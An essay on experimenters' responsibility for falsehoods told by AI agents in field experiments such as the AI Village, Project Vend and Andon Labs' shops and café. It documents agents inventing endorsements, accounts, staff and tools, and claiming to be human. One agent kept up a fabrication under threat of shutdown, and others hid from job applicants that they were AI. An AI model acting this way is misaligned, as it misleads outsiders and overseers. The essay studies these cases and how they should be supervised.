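# Experimenters' responsibility for unplanned lies and harms by their AI agents

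## Agents, experimenters and three senses of responsibility

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a payment card, which chooses its own steps towards a goal that someone has set. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes agents more generally as able to perceive an environment and act on it "in a goal-directed and autonomous way". Researchers and companies now run such agents on the open internet to see what they will do, with real email accounts and sometimes real money. Some of these agents have sent strangers false statements that nobody planned, including invented endorsements, false identities and promises that no one could keep. People disagree about who is responsible for these statements, and loose use of the words "agent", "lie" and "responsible" makes the disagreement harder to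 settle.

### The parts of a field experiment

The language model in an agent only takes in text and images and puts out text. The model developer is the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. To act, the model needs a scaffold, which is software that repeatedly gives it a list of tools, carries out its choice and feeds back the result, while keeping a memory for it. The scaffold builder is whoever writes that software. The experimenter is the person or organisation that sets the agent's goal, gives it access to the world and runs it to see what it does. Outsiders are people the agent deals with who have not agreed to take part.

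In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) describe a growing family of such tests. An agent works on a long, messy task, usually among live users and services, and researchers then read its logs (the record of what it did) instead of relying on a single score. In their own trial, they had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and take it through Apple's App Store review. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent program. The researchers gave it a virtual Mac, a Gmail account, a GitHub account for hosting code and an Apple developer account.

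The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent entered a made-up phone number on Apple's form, of the kind reserved for fictional use, although it had asked the researchers for help when it could not find its login details. The researchers checked on progress every day but learned of the number only from a later review of the logs. The falsehood was small, but nobody on the team wrote it or asked for it, and it went to a company outside the experiment.

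Publishing an app is a fairly narrow goal, whereas an open-ended agent has a broad goal and many ways to pursue it, with no list of permitted steps. The best-documented examples come from the AI Village, which the research initiative AI Digest has run since April 2025. Its agents have their own computers, pursue shared goals and talk in a group chat. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that one of those goals was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can".

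### The route of one email

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the system in enough detail to trace a single message through it. Suppose one of the agents has helped build a website for people on low incomes and now emails a charity to recommend it.

The events that lead to the email begin when the organisers set a goal. They post it in the group chat, usually on a Monday, and repeat it in the system prompt, the background instructions the model receives at every step. They could have picked a goal that didn't call for contact with strangers, or added a line about what the agent may tell strangers.

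The Village server then sends the model those instructions, the agent's notes and the latest events in the Village. The model returns text that selects a tool, for instance one that types a paragraph into Gmail. The model developer does not take part in writing this email, but the way it trained the model affects how readily the model makes up plausible details when it lacks information.

Many of the email's facts will come from the agent's notes. After every 40 actions the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep, and when the notes grow too long the agent has to shorten them. A scaffold builder could have made the agent store the charity's letters beside its summary of them, or a source beside each claim. The Village's organisers built their own scaffold, so they are both experimenters and scaffold builders. In the app trial, OpenClaw's makers built the scaffold, and Kapoor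 and colleagues kept most of its default settings.

Before sending an outreach email, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text through a tool named "request outreach approval", and the organisers accept or refuse. They added this step after noticing that agents often overrated how valuable their messages were to recipients. The organisers still judge emails by their value to the recipient, which is different from checking the facts. Agents can reply without approval to anyone who wrote to them first. According to Binksmith, the organisers refuse an email by prompting the agent not to send it, and he doesn't mention anything that would block the agent from sending it anyway. Otherwise, the organisers typically send only one to four steering messages a week, because they want to observe what the agents do by themselves.

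The charity's employee is the last person the email reaches. She can doubt it, look up its claims or delete it. But she is the only person in the chain who could not have changed it before it was sent, and she never agreed to be involved.

### Planned deceptions and unplanned falsehoods

In a planned deception, the researcher scripts the falsehood, or at least the rule that calls for one, and the agent carries it out. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the AI Village, describes a game there that worked this way in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. At the start of each day, every agent secretly rolled a virtual die. An agent that rolled a one had to slip a reference to an egg into the code of a shared computer game without getting caught, and it had only other agents to fool.

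If the targets had been people, there would have been little doubt about who was deceiving them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person can lie to other people through something that is not a person, as when a customer types false answers into a bank's cash machine. A researcher who instructs her agent to pose as a nurse lies through the agent in the same way.

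An unplanned falsehood is a false statement by an agent that the experimenter did not write, request or approve. The phone number on Apple's form is an example. If an experimenter reads and approves an email containing a false sentence, that falsehood doesn't count as unplanned, even if she failed to spot it, and she is responsible for how well she checked the email.

Both can occur in one experiment. During the egg game, one agent had a technical failure and the others voted it out. The next day an organiser told them that the failure had been real, but one agent still wrote in its notes that the expelled agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". The organisers had scripted deceit about eggs, but not this false accusation.

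### Why a falsehood need not be a lie

Whether an unplanned falsehood is a lie depends on the agent's state of mind, if it has one. On the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that they believe it. Falsity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but believes he is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied, even though the comrade happens to be there.

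Beliefs and intentions are hard to attribute to a language model. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) pragmatically treats a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps predict its behaviour. Even this looser standard is hard to apply, because what a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and a model readily takes a description of a situation as a cue to play a role.

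*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, keeps the traditional definition and makes belief measurable. A model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when it is not under pressure to deceive, provided its answers to related questions are consistent. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows from research on animal behaviour and defines deception without reference to intention, as a misrepresentation that can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. An invented endorsement in a promotional email fits this definition fairly well. Under MASK's definition, it could be a lie only if the same model, when not under pressure, answered that the endorsement did not exist.

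*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists jokes, fiction, role play and mere error among the ways to say something false without lying. Agents that run for weeks and work in groups can also do so in other ways, which often start with confabulation, where the model fills a gap with something that sounds right. Tekofsky found that o3, an OpenAI model, did this habitually. When it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, for example, it made up a name and password as placeholders. She guessed that the warning that such details are invented gets lost when the model later rewrites its notes. A comparison with the other models in the Village showed that o3 often produced placeholder data and afterwards treated it as real.

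The notes do harm even when nobody has made anything up. Kozobarich explains that a summary tends to keep the conclusion and lose the doubts and the reasoning behind it. An entry stating that the agent checked a document thoroughly can remain after every record of what the check involved is gone, and the agent then takes that entry as settled fact in the next session.

Agents also copy false claims from one another. While the agents were organising an event, o3 referred to a nonexistent contact list of 93 people. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, reports that belief in the list spread to every other agent through what she calls sycophantic agreement, and took up more than eight hours of their time. An agent that repeats such a claim to an outsider is passing on what its prompt contains, and something similar happened with the endorsements in the Village's emails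 to charities.

None of this rules out deliberate fabrication. Tekofsky at first saw no case in which an agent stated an intention to lie in its written reasoning and then lied. A later review of 109,000 summaries of that reasoning found only 64 cases of a stated intent to fabricate followed by the fabrication, such as false web addresses or reports of actions that never took place. Nobody can tell from these records how often agents fabricate deliberately without stating the intent, since a model may produce a self-serving falsehood without mentioning intent in its reasoning. For that reason, she declined to call most of what she found "lies".

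Deciding who is answerable does not require knowing whether the agent meant to deceive. The charity's employee was misled and lost an afternoon in either case, and the agent owns nothing with which to compensate her. People set the agent's goal, gave it accounts and let the email go out without a fact-check, and those choices can be judged without knowing what, if anything, the model believed. Evidence about intent still matters for choosing precautions, because better notes will help against honest confusion but do much less against a model that fabricates knowingly.

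### Care, blame and repair

"Responsible" has several meanings as well, and arguments about agents go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The duty of care applies before anything has happened. It is the duty to choose the agent's goal, tools and supervision sensibly, so that the agent does not mislead people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* describes blame as a response that may follow the judgment that a person is morally responsible for wrong or bad behaviour. A good excuse, such as ignorance that was not the person's fault, defeats blame.

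Repair means being liable to the person misled, either to correct the statement or to cover the loss. Someone can owe repair without having done anything wrong, just as a parent may pay for a neighbour's window that her child broke, even if she was watching the child carefully.

Being one of the causes of a lie or harm is not enough to make someone responsible for it in any of these three senses. The company that runs the mail servers helps to cause every false email that passes through them, but hardly anyone thinks it owes the recipients an apology.

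Many philosophers hold that people cannot be responsible for what they cannot control. Van de Poel and Sand, who write about risks that no one could have known beforehand, add that one has to ask what type of control each type of responsibility requires. Blame for a harm may require more control than responsibility for repairing it.

An invented case shows how different people can be responsible in each of the three senses. Ines, a university researcher, sets an agent to organise a street party. She knows that agents make things up, so she has every outgoing email held for half an hour in a queue where a person can stop it. Her assistant Tom has agreed to watch the queue that afternoon. The agent writes to a baker that the town council will pay for 200 rolls, which the council has not agreed to do. Tom is watching football instead of the queue, so the email goes out and the baker bakes the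 rolls.

Ines had the duty of care and appears to have met it. Tom took on part of that duty with his shift, and he is to blame. One might object that a queue that sends by default is a poor safeguard, in which case Ines shares some of the blame. The baker wants her money, and it makes sense for her to get it from the university, which employs them both and in whose name they ran the experiment. If Tom had been at his desk and a fault in the queue had released the email early, it would not be obvious that anyone was to blame, but the baker would still have lost the money for 200 rolls.

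There are three competing views about who is responsible in real cases of this kind. The first holds the experimenter responsible because she chose the goal, gave the agent access to the accounts and let it interact with people who had not agreed to it. The second is that nobody could have foreseen what an open-ended agent would do, so it is unfair to blame anyone, which leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap. The third divides the blame among the model developer, scaffold builder and experimenter according to what each could have changed.

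## What field-tested agents have told real people

Most of the public evidence about what agents say to people in field experiments comes from a few projects. Sage, the non-profit behind AI Digest, runs the AI Village. Anthropic and a start-up called Andon Labs put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and Andon Labs later gave another agent a boutique in the same city that was open to the public. In all of these projects, agents told people falsehoods that nobody had planned, but the people's positions differed greatly. Some were charity workers or job applicants who had never agreed to deal with an experiment, while others worked for AI companies and were trying to get the agent to make mistakes.

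### How a refusal became an endorsement

While the AI Village's goal was to reduce global poverty, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that screens people for benefits they may be entitled to. (Claude is Anthropic's family of models, and Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are its large, medium and small versions.) That agent and three others, running on Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 3.7 and Haiku 4.5, emailed charities about the tool. According to Tekofsky, the four agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, including a second batch to games journalists.

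One charity answered. Heifer International, which works with poor farming families, turned down Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 in separate replies from two employees. It told Sonnet 4.5 only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex.

Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this as a sign that the charity had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. The other agents started using the phrase, even Opus 4.1, which had received its own refusal from Heifer and understood it correctly.

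The claim then grew from one email to the next. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable". It told GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, that Heifer had tested how fast the pages loaded, though another Village agent, o3, had done that. A further email named Heifer's Senior Director as the tester. Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it, and made up one or two more charities that were supposedly about to start using it. After dozens of emails, Opus 4.1 was describing the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

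Misreading a polite refusal as interest explains only how these claims began. Heifer's replies never suggested adoption or worldwide deployment, and no other charity had signed up. At every step, Opus 4.1's scaffold showed it notes containing both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's talk of social proof. Tekofsky found no stated intent to exaggerate and thinks the most likely explanation is doublethink, meaning that the model held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

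In the second batch of emails, the agents wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts to promote a daily puzzle game they had made, a clone of the *New York Times* game *Connections*. The false claims in these emails did not stem from a misread letter. Sonnet 4.5 made things up from the start, claiming to have followed a channel called Wanderbots "for years". The other agents' emails were accurate for the first five to ten messages, then became less so. Haiku 4.5 claimed that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up in class. Sonnet 3.7 supplied testimonials and made up player numbers, and the only purpose it noted for the numbers was "to demonstrate relevance".

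Models from other companies also took part, but they sent too few emails for a fair comparison. GPT-5 sent seven, with the same false claim about Heifer and other made-up endorsements. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also sent seven, all truthful. Most of the Claude agents sent five to ten emails before they started inventing things about the game, so seven emails are not enough to show that Gemini would have stayed honest.

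Few of these claims reached anyone, but only by luck. The agents had also made up most of the email addresses, so just a few dozen messages arrived.

### The Christmas thank-you notes

Tekofsky's post about these emails came out on 21 November 2025. Sage did not tell the agents to stop writing to strangers at that point, and on Christmas Day their goal was to "do random acts of kindness". The programmer Simon Willison reconstructs what happened from the Village's online records in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025).

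An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers, including Rob Pike, who co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the internet. The agent found his email address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code on GitHub, which shows the author's email address. It then wrote and sent the message through the ordinary Gmail page over four short sessions. It had already thanked Anders Hejlsberg of Microsoft and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the language Python. Pike's email was the fifty-ninth message in the agent's sent folder. Another agent, GPT-5.2, thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing.

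The agent signed its email to Pike as Claude Opus 4.5 of the AI Village, and a notice at the bottom said he was dealing with an AI system whose conversations go online by default. The achievements the email praised were real. Even so, Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the money and toxic equipment that go into AI, and to such a machine thanking him for simple software.

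Willison sympathised. He had expected the agents to make mistakes, and in his view the mistakes in the November emails were beside the point. What he minded was that the organisers let agents write to strangers without any human review, since he thinks that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. (The approval tool for outreach emails, which Binksmith describes in his account of the Village, must therefore be a later addition.)

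The signature was accurate but still caused a misunderstanding. Willison saw several comments from people outraged that Anthropic would email anyone in this way, though Anthropic had only trained the model and had no part in running the experiment. Many readers know who makes Claude, but few of them will have heard of Sage.

Willison published his post on 26 December, and Binksmith, one of the Village's creators, replied, probably on the same day. He wrote that for "today's run" the organisers had added an instruction to the agents' prompt, and sent them messages, telling them not to send unsolicited emails. He conceded that the organisers should probably have done this during the poverty goal, when the agents started emailing organisations. He thought the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time, but said the reaction had been more negative than the organisers predicted. Hawking, in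 *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, called the reply breezy and quoted its defence of the whole project, that watching how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

The charities could complain both that the emails misled them and that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in an experiment. These complaints usually come together, but Pike could make only the second. A rule that agents must tell the truth and say what they are would not have spared him, even if every agent had followed it.

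### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a much more sheltered experiment. For about a month in spring 2025, Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Its instructions said that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also said that it was "a digital agent" and that people from Andon Labs would do physical work for it at an hourly fee. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program.

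Outsiders were hardly exposed to any of this, because the customers were Anthropic employees and the agent's email tool could not send real emails. When Claudius wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs handled the order without telling Claudius. The deception that the experimenters planned in Project Vend was therefore aimed at the agent.

Claudius also told customers falsehoods that nobody had planned. Customers paid through Venmo, a payment app, and for a time Claudius told them to send their money to an account it had made up. Anthropic mentions this in one sentence in a list of shortcomings, without saying how long the error lasted, whether anyone paid or whether a stranger owned an account of that name. An ordinary shop would have to find out, because its customers might have paid and received nothing.

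On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius reported discussing restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, but nobody by that name worked there. When a real employee of the lab pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for "alternative options for restocking services". Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract with the lab in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it said it would deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. According to VentureBeat's *Can AI run a physical shop?*, it told one employee that it was already waiting at the vending machine.

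Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. Claudius then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team, until it noticed that it was 1 April. Its notes describe a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke. Claudius told employees the same story and then stopped claiming to be human. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode.

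The staff were unlikely to believe Claudius's claim about the blazer, because they knew it was an AI. A customer who had only dealt with the shop by text message would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

Andon Labs later ran more shops of this kind. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users. The agents occasionally gave users false information, for instance about the progress of a special order. When someone objected, they usually apologised and corrected the information.

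When a member of the lab's staff asked an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 how it was ordering from Amazon, the agent described a script that filled a shopping cart and stopped just before payment. No such script existed. The staff member asked for details, and the agent gave him the script's name and a list of its inputs. He then warned that the lab might shut the system down for lying. The agent offered to stop preparing carts but never admitted that it had made the script up.

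When another agent, running on a smaller OpenAI model, claimed that a pricing team reviewed its prices, a staff member asked for the team members' names. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it had no actual names and must not fabricate real ones, then decided to "choose generic". It replied with four names, including that of a compliance officer called Maria Chen. This is closer to a lie than anything Tekofsky describes in the emails to charities, because the agent had just written that it didn't have the information. Still, both questions came from the lab's own staff, who were testing the agents and weren't fooled.

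Some agents also made promises they could not keep. One ran a "happy hour" in which everything cost a dollar, and confirmed that this included a Tesla Cybertruck. It also agreed to sell another customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. When someone asked whether the happy hour made financial sense, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and ended up cancelling the orders. Probably no one was counting on the truck, but a customer who ordered something ordinary, such as a box of gummy bears, could have expected it to arrive.

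A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (18 December 2025), explains what the two companies changed. They moved Claudius to newer models, opened shops in New York and London, and added tools for tracking costs and creating payment links. In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote low prices and over-optimistic delivery times. The companies then prompted it to check both before replying, and it began to quote higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

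Claudius still claimed powers it did not have. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It backed off when a colleague said it had no authority to employ anyone. It also announced that the business had elected an employee named Mihir as its chief executive. The vote had actually been about naming the agent that would manage Claudius, and another employee had talked Claudius into accepting a block of votes without evidence.

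### A boutique with real applicants

Andon Labs tried the same idea outside the office with Andon Market, a shop on a shopping street. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates the company's announcement to 9 April 2026. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco, and told an agent named Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a company credit card, an email account, a phone line and access to the shop's security cameras. It chose the shop's name, stock, prices and opening hours.

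The shop also has human staff, "because Luna knew that she needed them", according to the company, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, a recruitment site, and interviewed the applicants itself, offering some a job after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off before they had read about the role.

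Luna hired two people at first. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) says that Luna did not tell them up front in their interviews that an AI would be their only boss. One of them, Felix Johnson, asked during the interview process whether he would ever speak to a human, and Luna answered no.

Luna's answer to Johnson was true, so strictly speaking Luna kept silent and did not tell an unplanned falsehood. But people who answer a job advert and then talk to someone on the phone will normally assume that they are talking to a person. Luna said it kept silent because some applicants would have stayed away if they had known it was an AI. A model's account of its own conduct may not give the real cause, but this explanation makes the silence look worse. Leaving out a fact that would change people's decisions misleads them in much the same way as a false statement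 does.

Customers could learn about Luna more easily. Moneywise's *'It feels dystopian'* describes a welcome sign that reads "First AI run store!!!", and the shop's website, Andon Market, offers art prints "from your AI store owner". Calling Luna the owner is a stretch, since Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff. Even so, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* reports that some customers learned of the experiment only as they walked in. The same article calls Andon Labs an "arm" of Anthropic, though Anthropic describes the lab as a partner. As with the email to Pike, people could easily have taken a complaint to the wrong company.

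*Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes a similar, smaller case involving Bengt, another of Andon Labs' agents. Bengt hired a gig worker online to assemble a gym, gave him instructions by phone and watched him through a camera. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching. When the lab rang the man afterwards, it learned that he had guessed Bengt was an AI because it "sounded like a bot" on the phone. He found it funny and had no complaints. Bengt had paid him ten times the minimum wage. The lab considered both omissions mistakes and said it would make sure to disclose these things next time. The post is undated, but if this happened before Luna's interviews, Andon Labs knew about the problem when it let Luna start hiring.

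Luna made false statements as well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. According to its entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, which lists an NBC News report of 11 April 2026, Luna falsely claimed to have signed the lease and ordered products. The entry is weak evidence because its summaries are AI-generated and don't quote Luna or identify whom it told. The lease claim does fit with other reports, since one of the lab's founders said that people had helped Luna with the signing. The entry also includes a claim of emotional harm, inferred from the reaction of a painter who dealt with Luna, but doesn't explain what happened.

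Andon Labs employs the staff itself, with guaranteed pay, and told the press that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". These precautions protect the people Luna hired, but not the applicants who gave up their time for an interview without knowing that the interviewer was an AI.

The fullest customer's account is about incompetence more than deceit. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work on digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs in June. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorised the human employee to take payment. About two weeks of emails followed, with failed payment links, contradictory instructions and sometimes no answer from Luna, and the mugs arrived broken.

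### What the experimenters' accounts leave out

Most of what is known about the falsehoods told by Sage's, Anthropic's and Andon Labs' agents comes from the organizations themselves. Each decided which episodes to describe, and a funny or alarming episode is more likely to get into a blog post than a dull one. Self-reporting is no reason to think them dishonest. Andon Labs' business is finding failures, and Sage publishes logs so detailed that Willison could trace a single email through them within a day.

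It is impossible to work out from these reports how often an agent misleads an outsider. Tekofsky says that most of the roughly 300 emails contained errors, but she doesn't say how many of the few dozen that arrived were false. Her post originally said that the agents "sent" about 300 emails, as Willison's quotation from it shows, but now says that they "attempted to send" them, so far fewer people were affected than the original wording implied. Andon Labs gives the number of its users but not the number of their conversations or of the false statements in them. On most days users at every site tried several times to fool the agents, which probably produced more nonsense than there would be in an ordinary shop.

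The accounts also cover only what somebody noticed. In August 2025 Andon Labs could still read nearly every customer exchange, but it relied largely on other language models to check the rest of the agents' output. These models scanned short stretches of text for misbehaviour and often could not determine whether a statement was true. Such checks will miss a plausible invention like the pricing team unless someone knows that the team doesn't exist.

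The effects on recipients are the least known. Tekofsky does not report asking any charity whether it believed the claim about Heifer or spent time on it. Bengt's gym builder is the only recipient whom an experimenter is known to have called afterwards, and he may have been less critical because the experimenters had just paid him well. The other evidence comes from people who complained in public, such as Pike, the two doctors and a software maintainer whom an agent called MJ Rathbun attacked in a blog post. A charity worker could have believed a false email and passed it on to her director without anyone outside her office knowing.

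### The documented cases by type

None of these sources documents an agent obtaining money through a false claim. The closest case was the invented Venmo account. The AI Village's agents raised money for charity, $1,984 by 24 September 2025 according to Hawking, but none of the sources connects any of it to a falsehood.

The table includes two cases in which an agent did not disclose that it was an AI, because this misled people the same way a false identity would. It leaves out the email to Pike, which contained nothing false about its sender.

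| Type | What the agent claimed | Who received it | Known outcome | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Claudius: to be a person in a blazer who would deliver orders | Anthropic staff | Staff challenged it | Anthropic |
| Identity | Claudius: to have spoken to Sarah, an invented colleague | Andon Labs staff | An employee corrected it | Anthropic |
| Identity | Vending agent: to have a pricing team of four named people | Andon Labs staff | Staff were testing it | Andon Labs |
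| Identity | App-building agent: a made-up phone number | Apple | Apple approved the app | Kapoor and colleagues |
| Identity (silence) | Luna: did not always say that it was an AI | Job applicants | Two hired at first; effect on the others unknown | The Next Web, SFist |
| Identity (silence) | Bengt: did not say that it was an AI or was watching | A gig worker | He had guessed that it was an AI | *Towards a happy future with AI employers* |
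| Endorsement | Village agents: Heifer had validated or adopted their tool | Charities | Few emails arrived; effect unknown | Tekofsky |
| Endorsement | Village agents: teachers and healthcare organisations used their game | Games journalists, podcast hosts | Few emails arrived; effect unknown | Tekofsky |
| Credentials | Vending agent: to have a tool that filled Amazon carts | Andon Labs staff | The agent never admitted the invention | Andon Labs |
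| Credentials | Luna: to have signed the lease and ordered products | Unclear | Unclear | OECD |
| Promise | Vending agent: a Cybertruck for $1, and $50,000 of credit for $1,000 | Office customers | The agent cancelled happy-hour orders | Andon Labs |
| Promise | Claudius: delivery times that were too short | Anthropic staff | A later prompt made it check first | Anthropic |
| Promise | Claudius: a job at $10 an hour | An Anthropic employee | The agent backed off | Anthropic |
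| Money | Claudius: that customers should pay into an invented Venmo account | Anthropic staff | No word on whether anyone paid | Anthropic |

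## The case for holding the experimenter responsible

The simplest view is that whoever decided to run an agent is responsible for its falsehoods, because that person gave a machine that makes things up the means to contact strangers. People who hold this view don't have to claim that the experimenter wanted the falsehood, or even that she could have guessed it.

### The argument from exposure and benefit

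The argument has five steps:

1. The experimenter chose to expose outsiders to the agent.
2. The outsiders did not agree to this and gain nothing from it.
3. The experimenter gains knowledge, publicity or both.
4. Only the experimenter could have declined to run the agent.
5. So the cost should fall on the experimenter when the agent misleads or harms outsiders.

The conclusion requires the moral principle that someone who puts others at risk for her own benefit, without asking them, shouldn't leave them with the losses. Most people accept this in ordinary life. A man who practises golf in a public park should pay for a windscreen he breaks, even if he is usually a good shot. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), by the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, proposes a similar principle for the law. It recommends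 that strict liability (liability without fault) should lie with the person who controls the risk of operating a technology and benefits from it.

A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026 fits the argument well, because its AI manager dealt with police and suppliers who had not agreed to help test an AI. Human baristas make the coffee, and the agent, called Mona and running on Google's Gemini, manages the business. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the lab's account of how Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. Mona enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back for revision. After a mistake in an order, Mona often sent suppliers several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY".

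The lab got much of what it wanted. In *The barista is human*, a report for the Associated Press, Brooks (2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs as saying the aim was to see "what ethical questions arise" when an AI employs people and runs a business. The café had spent more than three quarters of its budget of about $21,000 within a month, mostly on setting up, but the lab can learn what those questions are even if the café fails.

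Andon Labs does take some responsibility for the people inside its experiments. It directly employs the staff of its San Francisco shop, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Stockholm café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. According to Brooks, however, Mona still often messages the baristas outside working hours. These protections also don't help people outside the experiments, such as a supplier who spends an hour sorting out Mona's orders.

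Outsiders do gain something from these experiments. A supplier sold the café 6,000 napkins, and Bengt paid its gym builder ten times the minimum wage. If the experiments make later agents safer, everyone gains a little, including the charity workers who received false emails. But a benefit shared by everyone is a poor reason to leave the harm with the few people an agent happened to contact.

The experimenter wasn't strictly the only one who could have declined, since Google could refuse to supply its models for experiments like the café. But a model developer has many customers and usually won't know what each is planning, whereas the experimenter decides whether to let a particular agent deal with particular strangers. Her decision to launch also matters more than it would with ordinary software, because an agent can be hard to restrain later. Willison at first thought that Sage should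 have cut off its agents' email accounts instead of telling them not to write to people, but then realised that an agent with free use of a computer could open a webmail account elsewhere.

### A strict version and a fault version

People who accept the argument can disagree about how far the experimenter's responsibility extends. On the strict version, she is responsible for any lies her agent tells outsiders and any harm it does them, however careful she was. On the fault version, she is responsible only if she failed to supervise the agent, to intervene when something went wrong, or to correct the problem afterwards.

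The strict and fault versions lead to different results in a variant of the invented case of Ines, whose agent ordered 200 rolls and promised that the town council would pay. Suppose Ines tested the email queue the day before, and her assistant Tom is at his desk reading every email in it when a technical fault releases the message early. Tom notices within a minute and rings the baker, but she is busy baking and doesn't pick up until the rolls are done. On the strict version, Ines and her university owe the baker the price of the rolls. On the fault version they owe her nothing, because Ines chose a sensible safeguard, Tom watched it, and he corrected the falsehood as soon as he could. If Tom had kept quiet to avoid embarrassment, the experimenters would be responsible on the fault version too, because leaving a known falsehood uncorrected is a new wrong.

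The best reason for the strict version is that the baker loses just as much when nobody was careless. The fault version's best support is that nobody can name anything Ines should have done differently, short of not running the experiment. So the disagreement is about whether choosing to run a reasonable experiment makes her responsible for harm that results from bad luck.

The Expert Group recommends both versions, for different risks. It considers strict liability appropriate for technologies operated in public that may typically cause significant harm, such as AI-driven robots on the street. For less risky technology, it recommends that operators have a duty to choose the right system for the task, monitor it and maintain it, and that they be liable if they fail to. An agent that can only send emails probably belongs in the less risky group, so the report supports the strict version less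 than its general principle suggests. An agent that signs contracts or hires people is harder to classify.

The fault version is hard to apply in practice because outsiders rarely know what the experimenter did. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that, in the café's first two weeks, Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. On the strict version, Andon Labs is responsible for both impersonations. On the fault version, judging the lab requires facts that it can look up but a city official can't: whether anyone there was reading Mona's emails, and whether the lab had found out about one impersonation before the other happened. If it had, it would have much less of an excuse for the later one.

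The Expert Group would require producers to design systems that record what they do, where that is proportionate. If the records are missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to them, it says courts should presume the facts the records were needed to prove, unless someone shows otherwise. An experimenter who kept no logs would then have to prove that she had been careful, which in practice brings fault-based responsibility closer to strict responsibility.

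### Contacting strangers as a human decision

Willison says that contacting a stranger "needs to remain a uniquely human decision," and adds that true agency is the one thing AI agents can never have. On his view, an experimenter is at fault as soon as she lets an agent decide whom to write to, even if everything it writes is true and no one is misled.

Willison considers the café much worse than the email. Pike received one unwanted message, while the suppliers had to correct mistakes that no person had checked, and the police had to deal with a useless drawing. Willison doesn't think it is ethical to run experiments that "steal time from people", and he wants human operators to stay in the loop for any outbound action that affects others.

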